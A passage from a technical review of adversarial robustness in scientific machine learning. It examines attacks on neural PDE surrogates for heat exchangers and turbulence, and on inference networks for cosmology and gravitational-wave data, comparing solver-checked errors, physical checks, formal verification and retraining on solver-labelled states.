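In an illustrative case, the parent input is 0.200 from its nearest reference sample, and the model's error there is 2 per cent. An attack of size 0.02 moves the input to a distance of 0.201 and raises the error to 40 per cent. Random changes of the same size give an average error of 2 per cent, so the size of the change can't explain the failure. Legitimate inputs at a distance of about 0.201 give an error of 5 per cent, which leaves 35 percentage points unexplained. Most of that difference must come from the direction of the change, so the model is fragile in a way that the input's distance from the training data does not explain.

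Other results would have supported different conclusions. If the legitimate inputs had errors of 38 per cent, extrapolation would explain nearly all of the failure. If the random changes had produced errors of 35 per cent, the model would be unreliable under ordinary noise and the attacker's skill would hardly matter. If the parent's error had been 39 per cent, the attack would have caused almost none of the failure, much as in the Helmholtz case.

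The original result doesn't rule out that the input is artificial. The attack may have added a fine ripple that barely changes the L2 distance and that no legitimate input contains. The whitened distance would help check this. If the input is artificial, the weakness matters a great deal where someone could tamper with the data, but much less where the only threat is unusual weather or a worn pump. The result for one parent input could also be a fluke, so a tester should repeat the comparison on many.

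The solver runs take most of the computing time. With one attacked input, its parent, 20 random changes and 20 legitimate inputs, the example needs 42 runs, or 84 hours at two hours each. Developers who saved the solver's answers for their held-out inputs, including the parent, need only 21 new runs. For small benchmark equations that a solver handles in a fraction of a second, computing time is no reason to skip any of the runs.

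### Physical checks

Some errors can be detected without running the solver. A prediction is wrong if it contains a negative density or shows a closed system gaining mass. But a prediction can pass all such checks and still be wrong.

*PDECheck* (Shikhman, 2026) demonstrates this with a software tool for auditing surrogates that predict how a system changes over time. The tool checks properties such as mass balance and positivity. It also checks composition, the requirement that one long prediction step give the same result as two shorter steps covering the same time. Shikhman tested the tool on deliberately faulty models, including one that returned its input unchanged. That model's error was 7.3 per cent, yet it passed the mass-balance and composition checks perfectly, because an unchanging state loses no mass and is the same after one step or two.

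The perturbation response is the PDECheck check most directly relevant to attacks. It compares how much the model's output and the solver's output change when the input changes slightly, and divides the mismatch by the size of the solver's change. The unchanging model failed badly, scoring 3.8 where a perfect model scores zero. Another faulty model added the same spurious amount to every prediction. Its error was 7.9 per cent, but its response score was almost perfect because the spurious amount cancelled when the tool subtracted one prediction from the other. The mass-balance check caught that fault. An auditor therefore needs to measure the model's error against the solver as well as its response.

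A full audit at two prediction times calls the surrogate 12 times instead of twice, which takes very little computation compared with a slow simulation. But the perturbation response also requires the solver's output for the altered input, which the public benchmark data that Shikhman used did not include. None of the tool's diagnostics measures distance to the training data, so an investigator would have to add the nearest-sample search.

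Physical checks also need a baseline, because solver data on a coarse grid do not satisfy them exactly. In one eighth of the domain of a compressible-flow benchmark, Shikhman measured a mass-balance error of 0.0037 for one network. The reference simulation's error was 0.0031, so most of the network's apparent violation may have come from how the check approximates the flow.

For some equations, a physical check can also limit how large the solver-checked error could be. Write a linear equation as Au = x, where x is the input and u the correct solution. Substituting the model's output f(x) leaves a residual r = Af(x) − x, which anyone can compute without running the solver. Huang and colleagues use the fact that r equals A applied to the model's error e, which gives

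‖e‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖.

A small residual guarantees a small error, provided ‖A⁻¹‖ is not too large. For the Helmholtz equation, ‖A⁻¹‖ is the largest response per unit of input change, which grows near resonance. Among the settings tested, the same residual could therefore correspond to an error 17 times larger in the one closest to resonance than in the one farthest from it. This comparison assumes that the output meets the boundary conditions exactly, which a network may not do. Huang and colleagues' version of this guarantee for nonlinear equations also assumes that the model's error is below a certain limit, so it may not cover a model whose error an attack has made large.

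### Formal verification of very small operators

Every method so far examines one input at a time, whereas formal verification covers a whole region of inputs. It either proves that a property holds for all of them or finds one that breaks it. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Baheri and Laguna Peralta, 2026) applies it to Fourier neural operators. Once the weights and the grid are fixed after training, the Fourier part of such a network amounts to multiplication by a matrix. The rest is linear steps and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. A logic program called Z3 can represent this calculation exactly and check all the inputs in the region at once.

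The inputs had to lie between 0 and 5, and neighbouring values could differ by at most 15/N on a grid of N points. This excludes sharp spikes on the finer grids, so a counterexample cannot be dismissed as an isolated bad reading. These limits still don't define the training distribution, because they don't specify which inputs are likely.

Baheri and Laguna Peralta tested ten networks, each with 85 to 117 parameters, on an equation for a substance that drifts, spreads and decays. The total mass should never grow, but for every network Z3 found an input that raised the predicted average concentration by more than the tolerance of 0.05. Z3 proved that concentrations stay positive for two networks, neither of which has ReLU units. It found counterexamples for five others and ran out of time on the remaining three. A simpler gradient-based search found violations in all three of those.

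The method does not yet extend to surrogates of practical size. Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so 16 units allow up to 65,536 combinations. A production network with 128 grid points and 32 channels would need matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 entries. Baheri and Laguna Peralta tried a shortcut that replaces the Fourier part with a constant. It handled networks with up to 3,249 parameters, but its proofs apply only to the simplified network.

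Even a valid proof guarantees only the property it states. A network with a positivity proof will never predict a negative concentration within the region the proof covers, even if an attacker chose the input, but its predictions can still be far from the solver's answer.

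## What have attacks on models that replace simulators shown?

Researchers have greatly changed the outputs of surrogate models by altering only a few inputs, but how much of that change is error depends on the reference answer they used. Roy and colleagues attacked four surrogates of a heat exchanger, while Roy, Chakraborty and Alam and Sun attacked surrogates of simpler fluid equations. In *Staying on the Attractor*, Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a surrogate of three-dimensional turbulence magnifies small changes.

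| System | Network | Allowed change | Result | Random changes | Solver run on altered inputs | Distance to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat exchanger | Four neural operators | 1 to 10 of 102 values | Error of 1.3–1.5% on ordinary inputs; output changed by up to 37–63% under attack | Changed the output by over 30% in 0–8.7% of cases | None reported | Argued, not measured |
| Burgers' equation | DeepONet | A smooth bump up to 0.3 high | Error rose from 3.27% to 12.15% | None reported | Yes | Not reported |
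| Navier–Stokes equations | Fourier neural operator | Limited total length | Loss rose from 34.82 to 263.9 for one input | Compared in training | Yes | Nearest samples supplied answers for some attacks |
| Turbulence | U-Net | 0.1% of the field's length | Network magnified its worst direction 2.86 times; solver's worst was 1.036 | Network 1.04 times, solver 0.417 | Yes | Not reported |

Where the distances are missing, the published details are often enough to estimate them.

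### Altered readings in a heat exchanger

The four heat exchanger networks learned from 1,236 simulations, each taking 45 to 90 minutes. Roy and colleagues attacked them with differential evolution, a search that repeatedly combines candidate changes and keeps the more damaging ones. Each candidate replaced up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the 102 input values. A new value had to lie within one standard deviation of the training average, or between 4.25 and 4.77 metres per second for the inlet speed. This rule limits the new value, not the size of the change, so a speed of 4.0 could rise by 19 per cent to 4.77.

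An attack counted as successful if the relative change

‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

exceeded a threshold, usually 30 per cent. Both outputs in this formula come from the network. The solver's answer at the altered input, S(x+δ), does not appear, and Roy and colleagues report no new simulations. Their figure of about 1.5 per cent for ordinary inputs does compare the network with the solver. The headline result, a rise in error from about 1.5 per cent to between 37 and 63 per cent, therefore puts two different quantities side by side.

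The headline also mixes results from different attacks. It refers to changes in fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs, or one value out of 102. No attack that altered one value changed the output by as much as 40 per cent. The 63 per cent figure is the largest change for a single network, S-DeepONet, and required altering at least three values. The average change over successful attacks ranged from 24 to 42 per cent, depending on the network.

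The next table gives the percentage of the 310 test inputs for which the search changed the output by more than 30 per cent.

| Network | 1 value altered | 3 values | 10 values | 10 values at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4 | 13.1 | 36.1 | 0.6 |
| NOMAD | 8.6 | 22.6 | 62.3 | 1.6 |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5 | 25.2 | 29.6 | 8.7 |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 8.7 |

Random replacements within the same limits rarely passed 30 per cent, so ordinary noise would seldom have such an effect. The comparison is weaker evidence of what the optimisation added, because the search had far more tries. With three altered values, it kept 120 candidates for up to 150 rounds, which allows up to 18,000 evaluations per input, compared with 50 random trials. There are 171,700 ways to choose 3 values out of 102, so 50 random draws would probably miss the damaging combinations even if a longer random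 search could find them.

Which value an attack alters helps show whether the resulting change in output is an error or a correct response. Every successful single-value attack on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed either the inlet speed or the inlet temperature. The training generator draws these two independently of each other and of the wall heating, so replacing one with a value from the middle of its range produces another ordinary input that the generator could have drawn. The networks' average error on such inputs is about 1.5 per cent. Unless the search found rare inputs with much larger errors, most of a 30 per cent change in output was probably the correct response to a faster or warmer flow.

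The results for the separate output fields support the same conclusion. Across all four networks, successful single-value attacks changed the pressure by 61 to 73 per cent, one velocity component by 35 to 47 per cent, and the other two by 13 to 17 per cent. Networks with such different designs are unlikely to make the same mistake in such similar proportions. All of these outputs also passed a standard check that flags values more than three standard deviations from those for unaltered test inputs. Roy and colleagues treat this as evidence that the attacks are hard to detect, but correct outputs would pass the check too.

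Pressures in the training data run from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, so a 60 per cent change in the pressure itself would have failed that check by a wide margin. The percentages probably refer to outputs that the researchers had rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Zero is the middle of that scale, so a modest physical change can be a large percentage of a field whose values are close to zero.

A search for the nearest sample could have answered much of this without a new simulation. The ordinary inputs vary only in speed, temperature and the height of the heating curve. If each of these three ranges is scaled to length 1, the nearest of 1,236 random samples is typically about 0.05 away. The solver's stored answer for that sample would have shown roughly what the output should have been.

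The attacks on S-DeepONet look more like real failures. This network reads the 100 wall-heating values in order and updates an internal summary after each one, so the last few values strongly influence the result. With three values altered, the attacks concentrated on the end of the wall, and 94.5 per cent of them succeeded. If the training profiles follow the half sine wave that the study specifies, they stay below about 2,000 watts per square metre at the last three points, while the smallest value an attack could insert was 6,285. In that case, these attacks created a jump where the training data never contain one.

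Roy and colleagues argue that such inputs would pass a Mahalanobis check, because each replaced value adds at most 1 to a squared distance that is normally around 102. They did not calculate the distance, and their argument treats the 102 values as independent, but the height of the heating curve determines all 100 wall values. A distance that accounted for this would be enormous, because it would divide the jump by a spread of almost zero. They also say that the altered inputs lie in the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training inputs. But a profile with a jump cannot lie there, because any weighted average of half sine waves of the same width is another half sine wave.

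The attacks that would have been hardest to detect therefore probably did little harm to the prediction. Those most likely to have caused real errors would have been easy to detect. None of the successful attacks on S-DeepONet with three or more altered values passed even the output check. A few dozen new simulations would show whether this interpretation is right.

Roy and colleagues explain the differences between networks by how they spread their sensitivity over the inputs. With s_i for the size of the output's response to a small change in input i, they define an effective perturbation dimension,

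d_eff = (Σ s_i)² / Σ s_i².

This measure equals 1 if the network responds to a single input and 102 if it responds equally to all of them. POD-DeepONet scored 1.02, S-DeepONet 4.35, and the other two about 32. POD-DeepONet was nevertheless hard to push beyond 37 per cent, because it builds every output from 32 fixed patterns per field. The measure helps predict which inputs an attack will alter: for S-DeepONet's wall heating, the correlation between sensitivity and the search's choices was 0.99. But it describes only the network, and a good surrogate should respond strongly to inlet speed if the real flow does, so finding faults requires subtracting the solver's response.

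### Attacks on the gap between model and solver

Sun's attacks do this subtraction by maximising the solver-checked error, whereas the heat exchanger attacks maximised a version of the change in the model's output. Suppose one alteration moves both the model's and the solver's output by 1.0, and another moves only the model's output, by 0.3. Maximising the change in the model's output would select the first alteration, which causes no error, while maximising the solver-checked error would select the second.

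The attack needs the solver's derivative as well as its answer to find the damaging change efficiently. For a single output with error e = f − S, where f is the model's answer and S is the solver's, the slope of ½e² with respect to one input is (f′ − S′)e, where f′ and S′ are the derivatives with respect to that input. Suppose e is 0.1. If f′ is 3.0 and S′ is 2.8 for input A, the slope is 0.02. If f′ is 1.0 and S′ is 0.2 for input B, the slope is 0.08. Changing B therefore increases the error four times as fast, even though the model is three times as sensitive to A. An attack that recomputes the solver's answer but treats it as a constant would use f′e instead, which gives 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, so it would start by wrongly favoring A.

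For one Navier–Stokes input that Sun shows, an attack using the solver's derivative raised the loss from 34.82 to 263.9, a factor of 7.6. If that loss is a squared error, as in his definition, the error itself grew by a factor of about 2.8. The loss was measured against the solver's solution for the altered input, so none of the increase comes from a change in the correct solution. Across his experiments, the damage grew roughly as a power of the perturbation budget.

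For a small budget ε, the formula also relates the damage to the model's existing error e at the parent input. Sun shows that the largest possible increase in ½‖e‖² is approximately ε‖Jᵀe‖, where J is the matrix of differences between the model's and solver's responses. If the model is exactly right at the parent input, this estimate is zero, so a tiny attack has only a second-order effect. A model that already has some error there is easier to make worse.

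Roy, Chakraborty and Alam also ran the solver on the altered input. Their surrogate was a DeepONet, which combines one network that takes the input function with another that takes the position at which to evaluate the solution. They trained it on up to 600 simulations of Burgers' equation and used differential evolution to add the smooth bump described earlier. The error was 3.27 per cent on unaltered inputs and 12.15 per cent under attack. The error rose far less than in the heat exchanger study, but the equation, network and attack all differ, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to the better reference answer. The attack was not especially gentle either, since the bump could be 30 to 60 per cent as high as a typical input curve.

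Only part of the bump would be unlike the training data. The training curves are sums of waves at the four lowest frequencies. If they have no constant term, as the rule for their amplitudes suggests, such waves can reproduce about 72 per cent of the bump's squared length. The nearest possible curve of this kind would then be about half the bump's length from the altered input. Nearly all of the remaining difference would be a constant offset, which is easy to see on a plot and could equally come from a badly calibrated sensor. A search of only 600 stored curves would make this harder to detect, because the measured distance would also include the usual gap between an unaltered input and its nearest stored curve.

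This fragility also occurs in two-dimensional problems. Chen, Cao and Zhang audited Fourier neural operators and U-Nets on three two-dimensional flows in a 2026 paper in *Physical Review Research*, and Dai and colleagues report that the audit found both kinds of network fragile. Chen, Cao and Zhang also considered adversarial training, the usual remedy, impractical for such surrogates because every altered input needs a new simulation to supply the correct answer.

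### How a turbulence surrogate magnifies small changes

Dai and colleagues worked in three dimensions, where simulations require even more computation. Their main surrogate is a U-Net, a network that processes a field at several resolutions, with 28 million parameters. It receives the velocity and pressure of a turbulent flow on a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 points and predicts them a short time later. It then uses its own prediction as the next input and repeats this for hundreds of steps, which is called a rollout. Each step covers a twentieth of a turnover time, which is roughly how long a large eddy takes to turn over once.

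To compare the network with the solver, they added a small change to a flow state and measured how much larger or smaller it was one step later. For the solver, this amplification is

λ = ‖S(x+δ) − S(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

and for the network f replaces S. The length of δ was 0.1 per cent of the length of the velocity field in both cases. A value of 1 means that the change keeps its size, and a smaller value means that it fades.

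| Direction of the change | Solver | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |
| Random, mostly at fine scales | 0.417 | 1.04 |
| The network's own typical error | 0.94 | 1.06 |

The solver and the network have different worst directions, so the numbers in the top row do not refer to the same change, but they still set a lower limit on the network's error. If the solver amplifies no change by more than a factor of about 1.036, then it amplifies a change along the network's worst direction by at most that factor, while the network amplifies it by 2.86. The two outputs therefore differ by at least 2.86 − 1.036, or about 1.82, times the size of the change, which means at least 64 per cent of the network's response in that direction is error. The search may have missed a slightly worse direction for the solver, but only a far worse one could account for this difference.

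The cosine between the network's worst direction and the real flow's never exceeded 0.004 in absolute value, so the two are almost perpendicular. Nearly any two unrelated directions are in a space of several million dimensions. This indicates that the network's weakness has almost nothing to do with the instability of the real flow, so an engineer who studied only the physics would not find it.

Random changes serve as the control here, and the network amplifies them only slightly. It should shrink them, because viscosity in the real flow removes more than half of such fine-scale noise in a single step. This error is easy to overlook because an output that changes by the same amount as its input looks stable.

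Turbulence is chaotic, but its chaos seems too slow to make small differences grow this fast. Dai and colleagues ran the solver from pairs of nearly identical states, and the difference between them took 1.15 turnover times to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. At that rate, a discrepancy of 5 per cent would reach about 14 per cent in 1.15 turnover times. Rollouts of the ordinary network failed in about the same time, typically because their total energy had grown more than sevenfold. The figure of 2.86 comes from a single training run of this network, one that failed after 13 steps. The median time to failure over three training runs was 21 steps.

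### Failures that need no attacker

The turbulence results show why a failure can be both adversarial and outside training coverage. A turbulent flow driven at a steady rate keeps returning to a limited set of velocity fields, which Dai and colleagues call its attractor. Every training state comes from the attractor, so the network learns how the flow moves from one such state to the next, but the data hardly constrain its response to states off the attractor. An attack searches for the perturbation that this untrained response amplifies most. The resulting input is adversarial because an optimiser chose it, and it is outside training coverage because it lies off the attractor.

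An ordinary rollout moves slightly off the attractor even without an attacker, because the network's prediction after one step is wrong by about 5 per cent and becomes the next input. Dai and colleagues later trained with attacks of 5 per cent to match this error. The real flow never produces such inputs, but the surrogate produces similar ones every time it runs for more than one step, so they should not be dismissed as artificial.

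The size of the failure depends on the direction of the change as well as on lack of coverage. Random changes also move the state off the attractor, but the network amplifies them by a factor of only 1.04. A distance measures only how far the input has moved, so it does not capture direction.

The L2 distance to the nearest training frame would not reveal the perturbation. The study used about 1,800 training frames from 11 simulations. Two unrelated flow fields of equal strength differ by about √2, or 1.414, times the length of either one. If a new state is about that far from its nearest training frame, a perpendicular change of 5 per cent of the state's length increases the distance to √(2 + 0.05²), or 1.415, times that length. That increase is less than a tenth of one per cent, and the nearest-frame distances of ordinary states would vary by much more.

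A whitened distance should do better because it divides each scale by its usual spread, which would make the network's fine-scale errors stand out. After a single step, the total error was small, but at one of the finest scales the error carried about three times as much energy as the flow itself. The ordinary network's output also violated physical checks on velocity gradients and incompressibility within four steps, well before its total energy left the normal range. When Dai and colleagues forced every output to be incompressible, the network still failed, after 14 steps instead of 13.

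### Training with the solver's new answers

If the network fails because its training data never covered such inputs, an obvious remedy is to add them. The correct label for an altered state x+δ is the solver's answer for that state, S(x+δ), but several common methods keep the answer for the unaltered state, S(x). The amplification table shows how wrong that label is. For fine random noise, it is off by only 0.417 times the size of the change, because the real flow removes most of the noise. For a change that resembles the network's own error, it is off by 0.94 times the size of the change. Training on that label would teach the network that such an error disappears in one step, when almost all of it remains.

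Dai and colleagues instead ran the solver from each altered state and used its output as the label. Of the 242 states they collected, 132 came from the network's own rollouts, at depths of 4 to 32 steps. Another 66 came from attacks that pushed the network to stop changing the flow, to magnify small changes, or to violate incompressibility and energy balance. The remaining 44 came from altering states along directions that the solver itself amplifies or strongly damps. These examples made up 30 per cent of the samples in further training, and ordinary states made up the rest.

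Median time to failure rose from 21 to 721 steps, or from about 1 turnover time to 36. Across five training runs, the higher median ranged from 705 to 784. A rollout counted as failed if its energy rose or fell by a factor of more than e² (about 7.4), or if the flow froze, meaning it changed by less than 3 per cent per step for three steps in a row. Under the same test, rollouts from four existing methods, which train on noisy inputs, train on short rollouts or clean up each prediction, lasted between 24 and 89 steps.

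The solver-labelled states work best in combination:

| Solver-labelled states in training | Steps to failure |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Solver directions only | 18 |
| Attacks and solver directions | 54 |
| Attacks only | 76 |
| Rollouts only | 86 |
| Rollouts and attacks | 139 |
| Rollouts and solver directions | 396 |
| All of them | 721 |

Training on attacks alone, the nearest equivalent of standard adversarial training, helped only a little. Training on rollouts alone kept the energy within bounds for 674 steps, but the flow had frozen by step 86, which an energy check would not have detected. Most of these figures come from single training runs, and some networks were initialized from others in the table, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact differences.

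To test whether more data alone could explain the improvement, Dai and colleagues gave another network 984 new frames from ordinary simulations, slightly more than the 968 that the solver had computed as labels. That network failed after 47 steps, so the choice of what to simulate evidently mattered more than the amount of simulation. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the control network differed in both its states and its labels. A more direct comparison used a network trained on off-attractor states with the old labels. Its predicted flow kept moving and its energy stayed within bounds, but its enstrophy, a measure of swirling motion that depends heavily on small eddies, drifted to 20 times the correct value, compared with 7.4 times for the full method.

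This procedure also answers part of Chen, Cao and Zhang's objection about the computation required. The attacks used only the network, and the solver ran once for each chosen state after the search. Finding and labelling all 242 states took about as long as 2 of the 48 training rounds.

Sun argues instead for putting the solver inside the search, and reports that closer use of the solver gives stronger attacks and more effective training. Dai and colleagues tried an attack that recomputed the solver's answer at every step. After training on the states it found, the network lasted 45 steps before failing, compared with 76 after training on the same number of states from the attacks that used only the network. The two results are compatible. Their attack treated the solver's answer as a constant, whereas Sun's most solver-dependent attack also uses its derivative. Dai and colleagues could not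 test that attack because their solver could not supply derivatives. They also judged success by the length of a rollout rather than by the error after one prediction.

The same remedy worked for Roy, Chakraborty and Alam on Burgers' equation. They repeatedly attacked the network, ran the solver on new inputs with bumps at the weak spots, and retrained. The error under attack fell from 12.15 to 1.74 per cent with the same budget of 600 simulations. Random bumps with correct labels reduced it only to 4.53 per cent, so choosing the inputs by attack helped. Adding a layer that compresses and rebuilds the input, to filter out unusual features, reduced the error further to 0.83 per cent.

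That last figure is lower than the same network's error on unaltered inputs, 1.21 per cent. The attack can leave an input unaltered by setting the height of the bump to zero, so the highest error it can cause on the same inputs should be at least 1.21 per cent. It must therefore have missed the maximum, maximised something other than this error or run on different inputs. The results also come from single training runs. Training and testing used the same type of attack, so the results do not show that the network would resist a different one.

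In the turbulence study, solver-labelled training removed the excessive amplification. Amplification in the network's worst direction fell from 2.86 to 1.01, close to the solver's 1.036. Across seven versions of the network, those with lower amplification tended to survive longer (rank correlation −0.93). One-step error, the standard test measure, was a poorer guide to survival. The version that lasted longest had a one-step loss 1.7 times that of the ordinary network, which failed after 21 steps.

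The training did not teach the network to damp fine noise. It still passed on random changes at 1.01 times their size, whereas the real flow reduces them to 0.417 times their size. The network lasted 721 steps, but its predictions became inaccurate much sooner. At step 15, the typical error was already 74 per cent of the size of the field, and by about step 20 the prediction was no closer to the true flow than a field of zeros. Chaos limits how long any model can follow a particular flow, so beyond that point Dai and colleagues ask only for realistic statistics, as developers of machine-learning weather models do.

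The gain also depended on the network. For a less turbulent flow, a simpler version of the training let the U-Net last 540 steps instead of 77. A Fourier neural operator given its own set of solver-labelled states improved only from 17 to 35 steps, and it still froze.

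## What have attacks on models that interpret measurements shown?

Researchers have also made inference networks, which interpret measurements, give wrong answers, but an ordinary instrument fault can look much like an attack. These networks usually learn from simulated measurements, because the true parameters are known only for simulations. Real telescopes and particle detectors have faults that the simulation leaves out, such as a badly calibrated sensor. The network has never learned to ignore such a fault, so the fault may shift its answer as much as an attack could. Statisticians call a model misspecified if it cannot account for the real data.

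When a measurement is altered, an inference network should infer the physical parameters that the altered measurement implies. Researchers can calculate this correct answer exactly only if they know how probable the measurement is under each choice of parameters. They know this for gravitational waves, but usually not for maps of the universe or particle collisions.

### A cosmology network and a hand-built instrument error

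Horowitz and Melchior created an example of this ambiguity in 2022. Their network took each simulated map of dark matter and estimated the density of matter in the universe and how strongly that matter clumps together. It gave each estimate as a normal distribution, with a centre and a width.

They altered the test maps in two ways. The attack took ten steps, each of which changed every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction increased the network's error. The other alteration imitated a miscalibrated detector or an overlooked effect in galaxy clusters, and depended only on the pixel's own value x:

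x_sys = x + β / (1 + e^(ax+b)).

Horowitz and Melchior tuned a and b by hand until the network's accuracy fell but the map looked almost the same. They then chose β so that the mean squared change was similar to the attack's.

To compare the results, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if the two are identical. The mean divergence between altered and unaltered outputs was 1.05 for the attack and 0.98 for the imitation instrument error. Between the two altered outputs it was 0.67, but this figure used a symmetrised version of the measure, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two.

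For two normal distributions of equal width, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. On that assumption, the attack typically moved the estimates by about 1.45 standard deviations and the instrument error moved them by about 1.40. If the two shifts had been at right angles, the divergence between the altered outputs would have been about 2.03. The reported 0.67 is much lower, so the two alterations tended to push the estimates in the same direction.

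All three figures are distances between outputs, not inputs. The network reduces each map to two centres and two widths, so very different maps can produce the same output. The resemblance between outputs therefore does not show that the two alterations looked alike, or that either altered map was close to a training map. Horowitz and Melchior gave both alterations about the same Euclidean length, so distance from the parent map could not have told them apart.

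The imitation instrument error was also adversarial, because Horowitz and Melchior selected it to mislead the network. Their result shows that a change resembling an instrument effect can do about as much harm as a pixel-by-pixel attack, but it does not show how often a real instrument would produce such a change.

The published formula is also puzzling. With the published values of a = 0.25, b = −15 and β = 3, it adds almost exactly 3 to every pixel with a value well below 60. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.1, so the two changes cannot have similar mean squared sizes if both use the same units. Reversing the sign of the exponent would confine the change to the densest pixels, which would better fit an effect in galaxy clusters.

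### Attacks on posterior estimates

Many inference networks estimate a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each set of parameters θ in light of a measurement x. Bayes' rule defines it as

p(θ|x) = p(x|θ) p(θ) / p(x),

where p(θ) is the prior and p(x|θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the measurement given the parameters. Traditional methods repeat a slow calculation for every new measurement. Amortised Bayesian inference does most of the work once, by training a network q(θ|x) on simulated pairs of parameters and measurements. The network can then process each new measurement very quickly.

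Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, attacked neural networks that estimate a posterior q(θ|x) over parameters θ from data x. On six benchmark problems and a model of a neuron, they searched for the change δ, of limited size, that maximised the KL divergence between q(θ|x) and q(θ|x+δ). Barely visible changes to the data drastically altered the estimated posterior.

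This objective compares two outputs of the same network, as in the heat exchanger study. The correct posterior also moves when the data change, but Gloeckler and colleagues argue that a sufficiently small change generally moves it only slightly. They also checked the network's estimated posterior without needing the correct one, by drawing parameters from the estimate, running the simulator with them, and comparing the simulated measurements with the network's input.

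After an attack, the simulated measurements matched neither the original data nor the altered data. In the neuron example, the original recording had one voltage spike and the altered recording looked nearly the same, but the parameters inferred from the altered recording produced two spikes. If the network had correctly followed a change in the posterior, the simulations would have matched the altered recording. The mismatch therefore points to a network error, much as a large error when checked against a solver does for a surrogate.

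Gloeckler and colleagues also asked whether the attacks worked by creating data that the simulator could not explain. They found signs of this in an epidemic model, so an attacked measurement can also be misspecified.

Their defence uses an approximation for small changes:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ I δ,

where I is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the estimated posterior responds to each input. For a single input and a normal output with centre m(x) and fixed width s, this matrix is just the number (m′/s)², where m′ is the slope of m(x). Suppose m′ = 2 and s = 0.1, which gives 400. A change of 0.05 in the input then moves the centre by 0.1, or one standard deviation, and the KL divergence is ½ × 400 × 0.05² = 0.5.

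The defence penalises the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries during training. It made the networks more robust without generating attacks at every training step. In the one-input example, the network can reduce the penalty by responding less to the data or by reporting a wider distribution. Both are mistakes if the measurement is informative. Gloeckler and colleagues found that the penalty distorts the posterior even with unlimited training data, so it trades some accuracy on clean data for robustness.

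These networks can also fail badly without an attacker. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, tested one on a problem with a known exact answer. The network estimated ten unknown numbers, each from one noisy reading. In training, each reading had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. When all ten readings were close to 2, the network reported almost no uncertainty and missed the correct posterior. Checking the readings one at a time would not have revealed the shift, because a single reading of 2 is ordinary. The average of all ten, however, was about 4.5 standard deviations from its usual value.

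### Importance sampling as a check on gravitational-wave results

When the likelihood is known, researchers can check a network's posterior directly. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) did this for DINGO, a network that estimates properties of merging black holes, such as their masses and sky position, from the recordings of the two LIGO detectors.

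Their method, importance sampling, starts with many sets of parameters θ₁, …, θ_n drawn from the network's answer. Each set receives the weight

w_i = p(x|θ_i) p(θ_i) / q(θ_i|x).

The numerator comes from the known likelihood and prior, and the denominator is the probability density that the network assigned. Parameters that the network proposes too often receive low weights, and those that it proposes too rarely receive high ones. If the network's posterior is exactly right, all the weights are equal. The effective number of samples is

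n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

and the sample efficiency is n_eff/n. For example, four equal weights give an efficiency of 100 per cent. Weights of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84, or about 1.7 effective samples, an efficiency of 43 per cent. Besides revealing errors, the weights can correct them, as long as enough effective samples remain. Across 42 real events, the median efficiency was 10.9 per cent with one model of the waves and 4.4 per cent with another, which still leaves thousands of effective samples out of the usual 100,000.

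The likelihood is related to the distances in a nearest-sample search. If the detector noise is Gaussian, the logarithm of the likelihood is a constant minus half the squared distance between the recording and the predicted wave, with the difference at each frequency divided by the usual noise at that frequency. The parameters with the highest likelihood therefore give the nearest predicted wave. Sample efficiency instead measures how well the network's whole posterior agrees with the posterior implied by the likelihood and prior.

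Dax and colleagues first tried to mislead DINGO with small changes to the recordings, but its output barely changed unless the alterations were large. They attribute this to the heavy noise in the training data and to the first layer, which is initialized with patterns from clean signals and so suppresses changes that do not resemble a wave.

They then dropped the size limit. An optimiser adjusted random noise for 400 steps until the network gave almost the same posterior as for GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected. The artificial recording looked different from the real one, so this attack was much less subtle than those on the neuron model.

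This attack targeted a simpler version of the network because the main version refines its answer repeatedly, which makes the gradients the attack needs intractable. The simpler network was already less accurate on the real GW150914 recording, with a sample efficiency of 1.48 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent for the main version. On the adversarial recording, its efficiency fell to 0.006 per cent. For 100,000 proposals, that is a drop from about 1,480 effective samples to 6. Importance sampling exposed this attack, but the result does not show how the main network would respond to an attack without a size limit.

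Other problems reduced the efficiency too. Where the table gives two percentages, they refer to the two wave models.

| Recording | Sample efficiency | Probable reason for a low value |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial recording, simpler network | 0.006% | Deliberate optimisation |
| Detector noise with a glitch and no signal | About 0.001% | Instrument fault |
| GW200129_065458 | 0.1% and 0.4% | A glitch, and possibly a motion of the black holes that neither wave model describes well |
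| GW200322_091133 | 0.0% and 0.1% | Possibly a noise fluctuation, with estimated masses near the edge of the training range |
| GW200220_124850 | 13.2% and 0.7% | For the lower value, a less accurate network for that wave model |

The glitch gave an even lower efficiency than the attack, so the cause cannot be determined from a low value. A low value means that the network's posterior disagrees with the likelihood and prior, which could be due to tampering, a faulty instrument, an unfamiliar signal or poor training.

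A high efficiency also does not prove that a measurement is genuine. If someone added a perfectly simulated wave to real detector noise, the network's output could agree with the likelihood even though no collision had happened. The same could happen with an instrument effect that resembled a wave. The efficiency can also look too high if the network never proposes parameters from some part of the correct posterior, because parameters that are never proposed get no weights that could reveal the gap. When the efficiency is low, Dax and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the results stabilize as the number of proposals grows.

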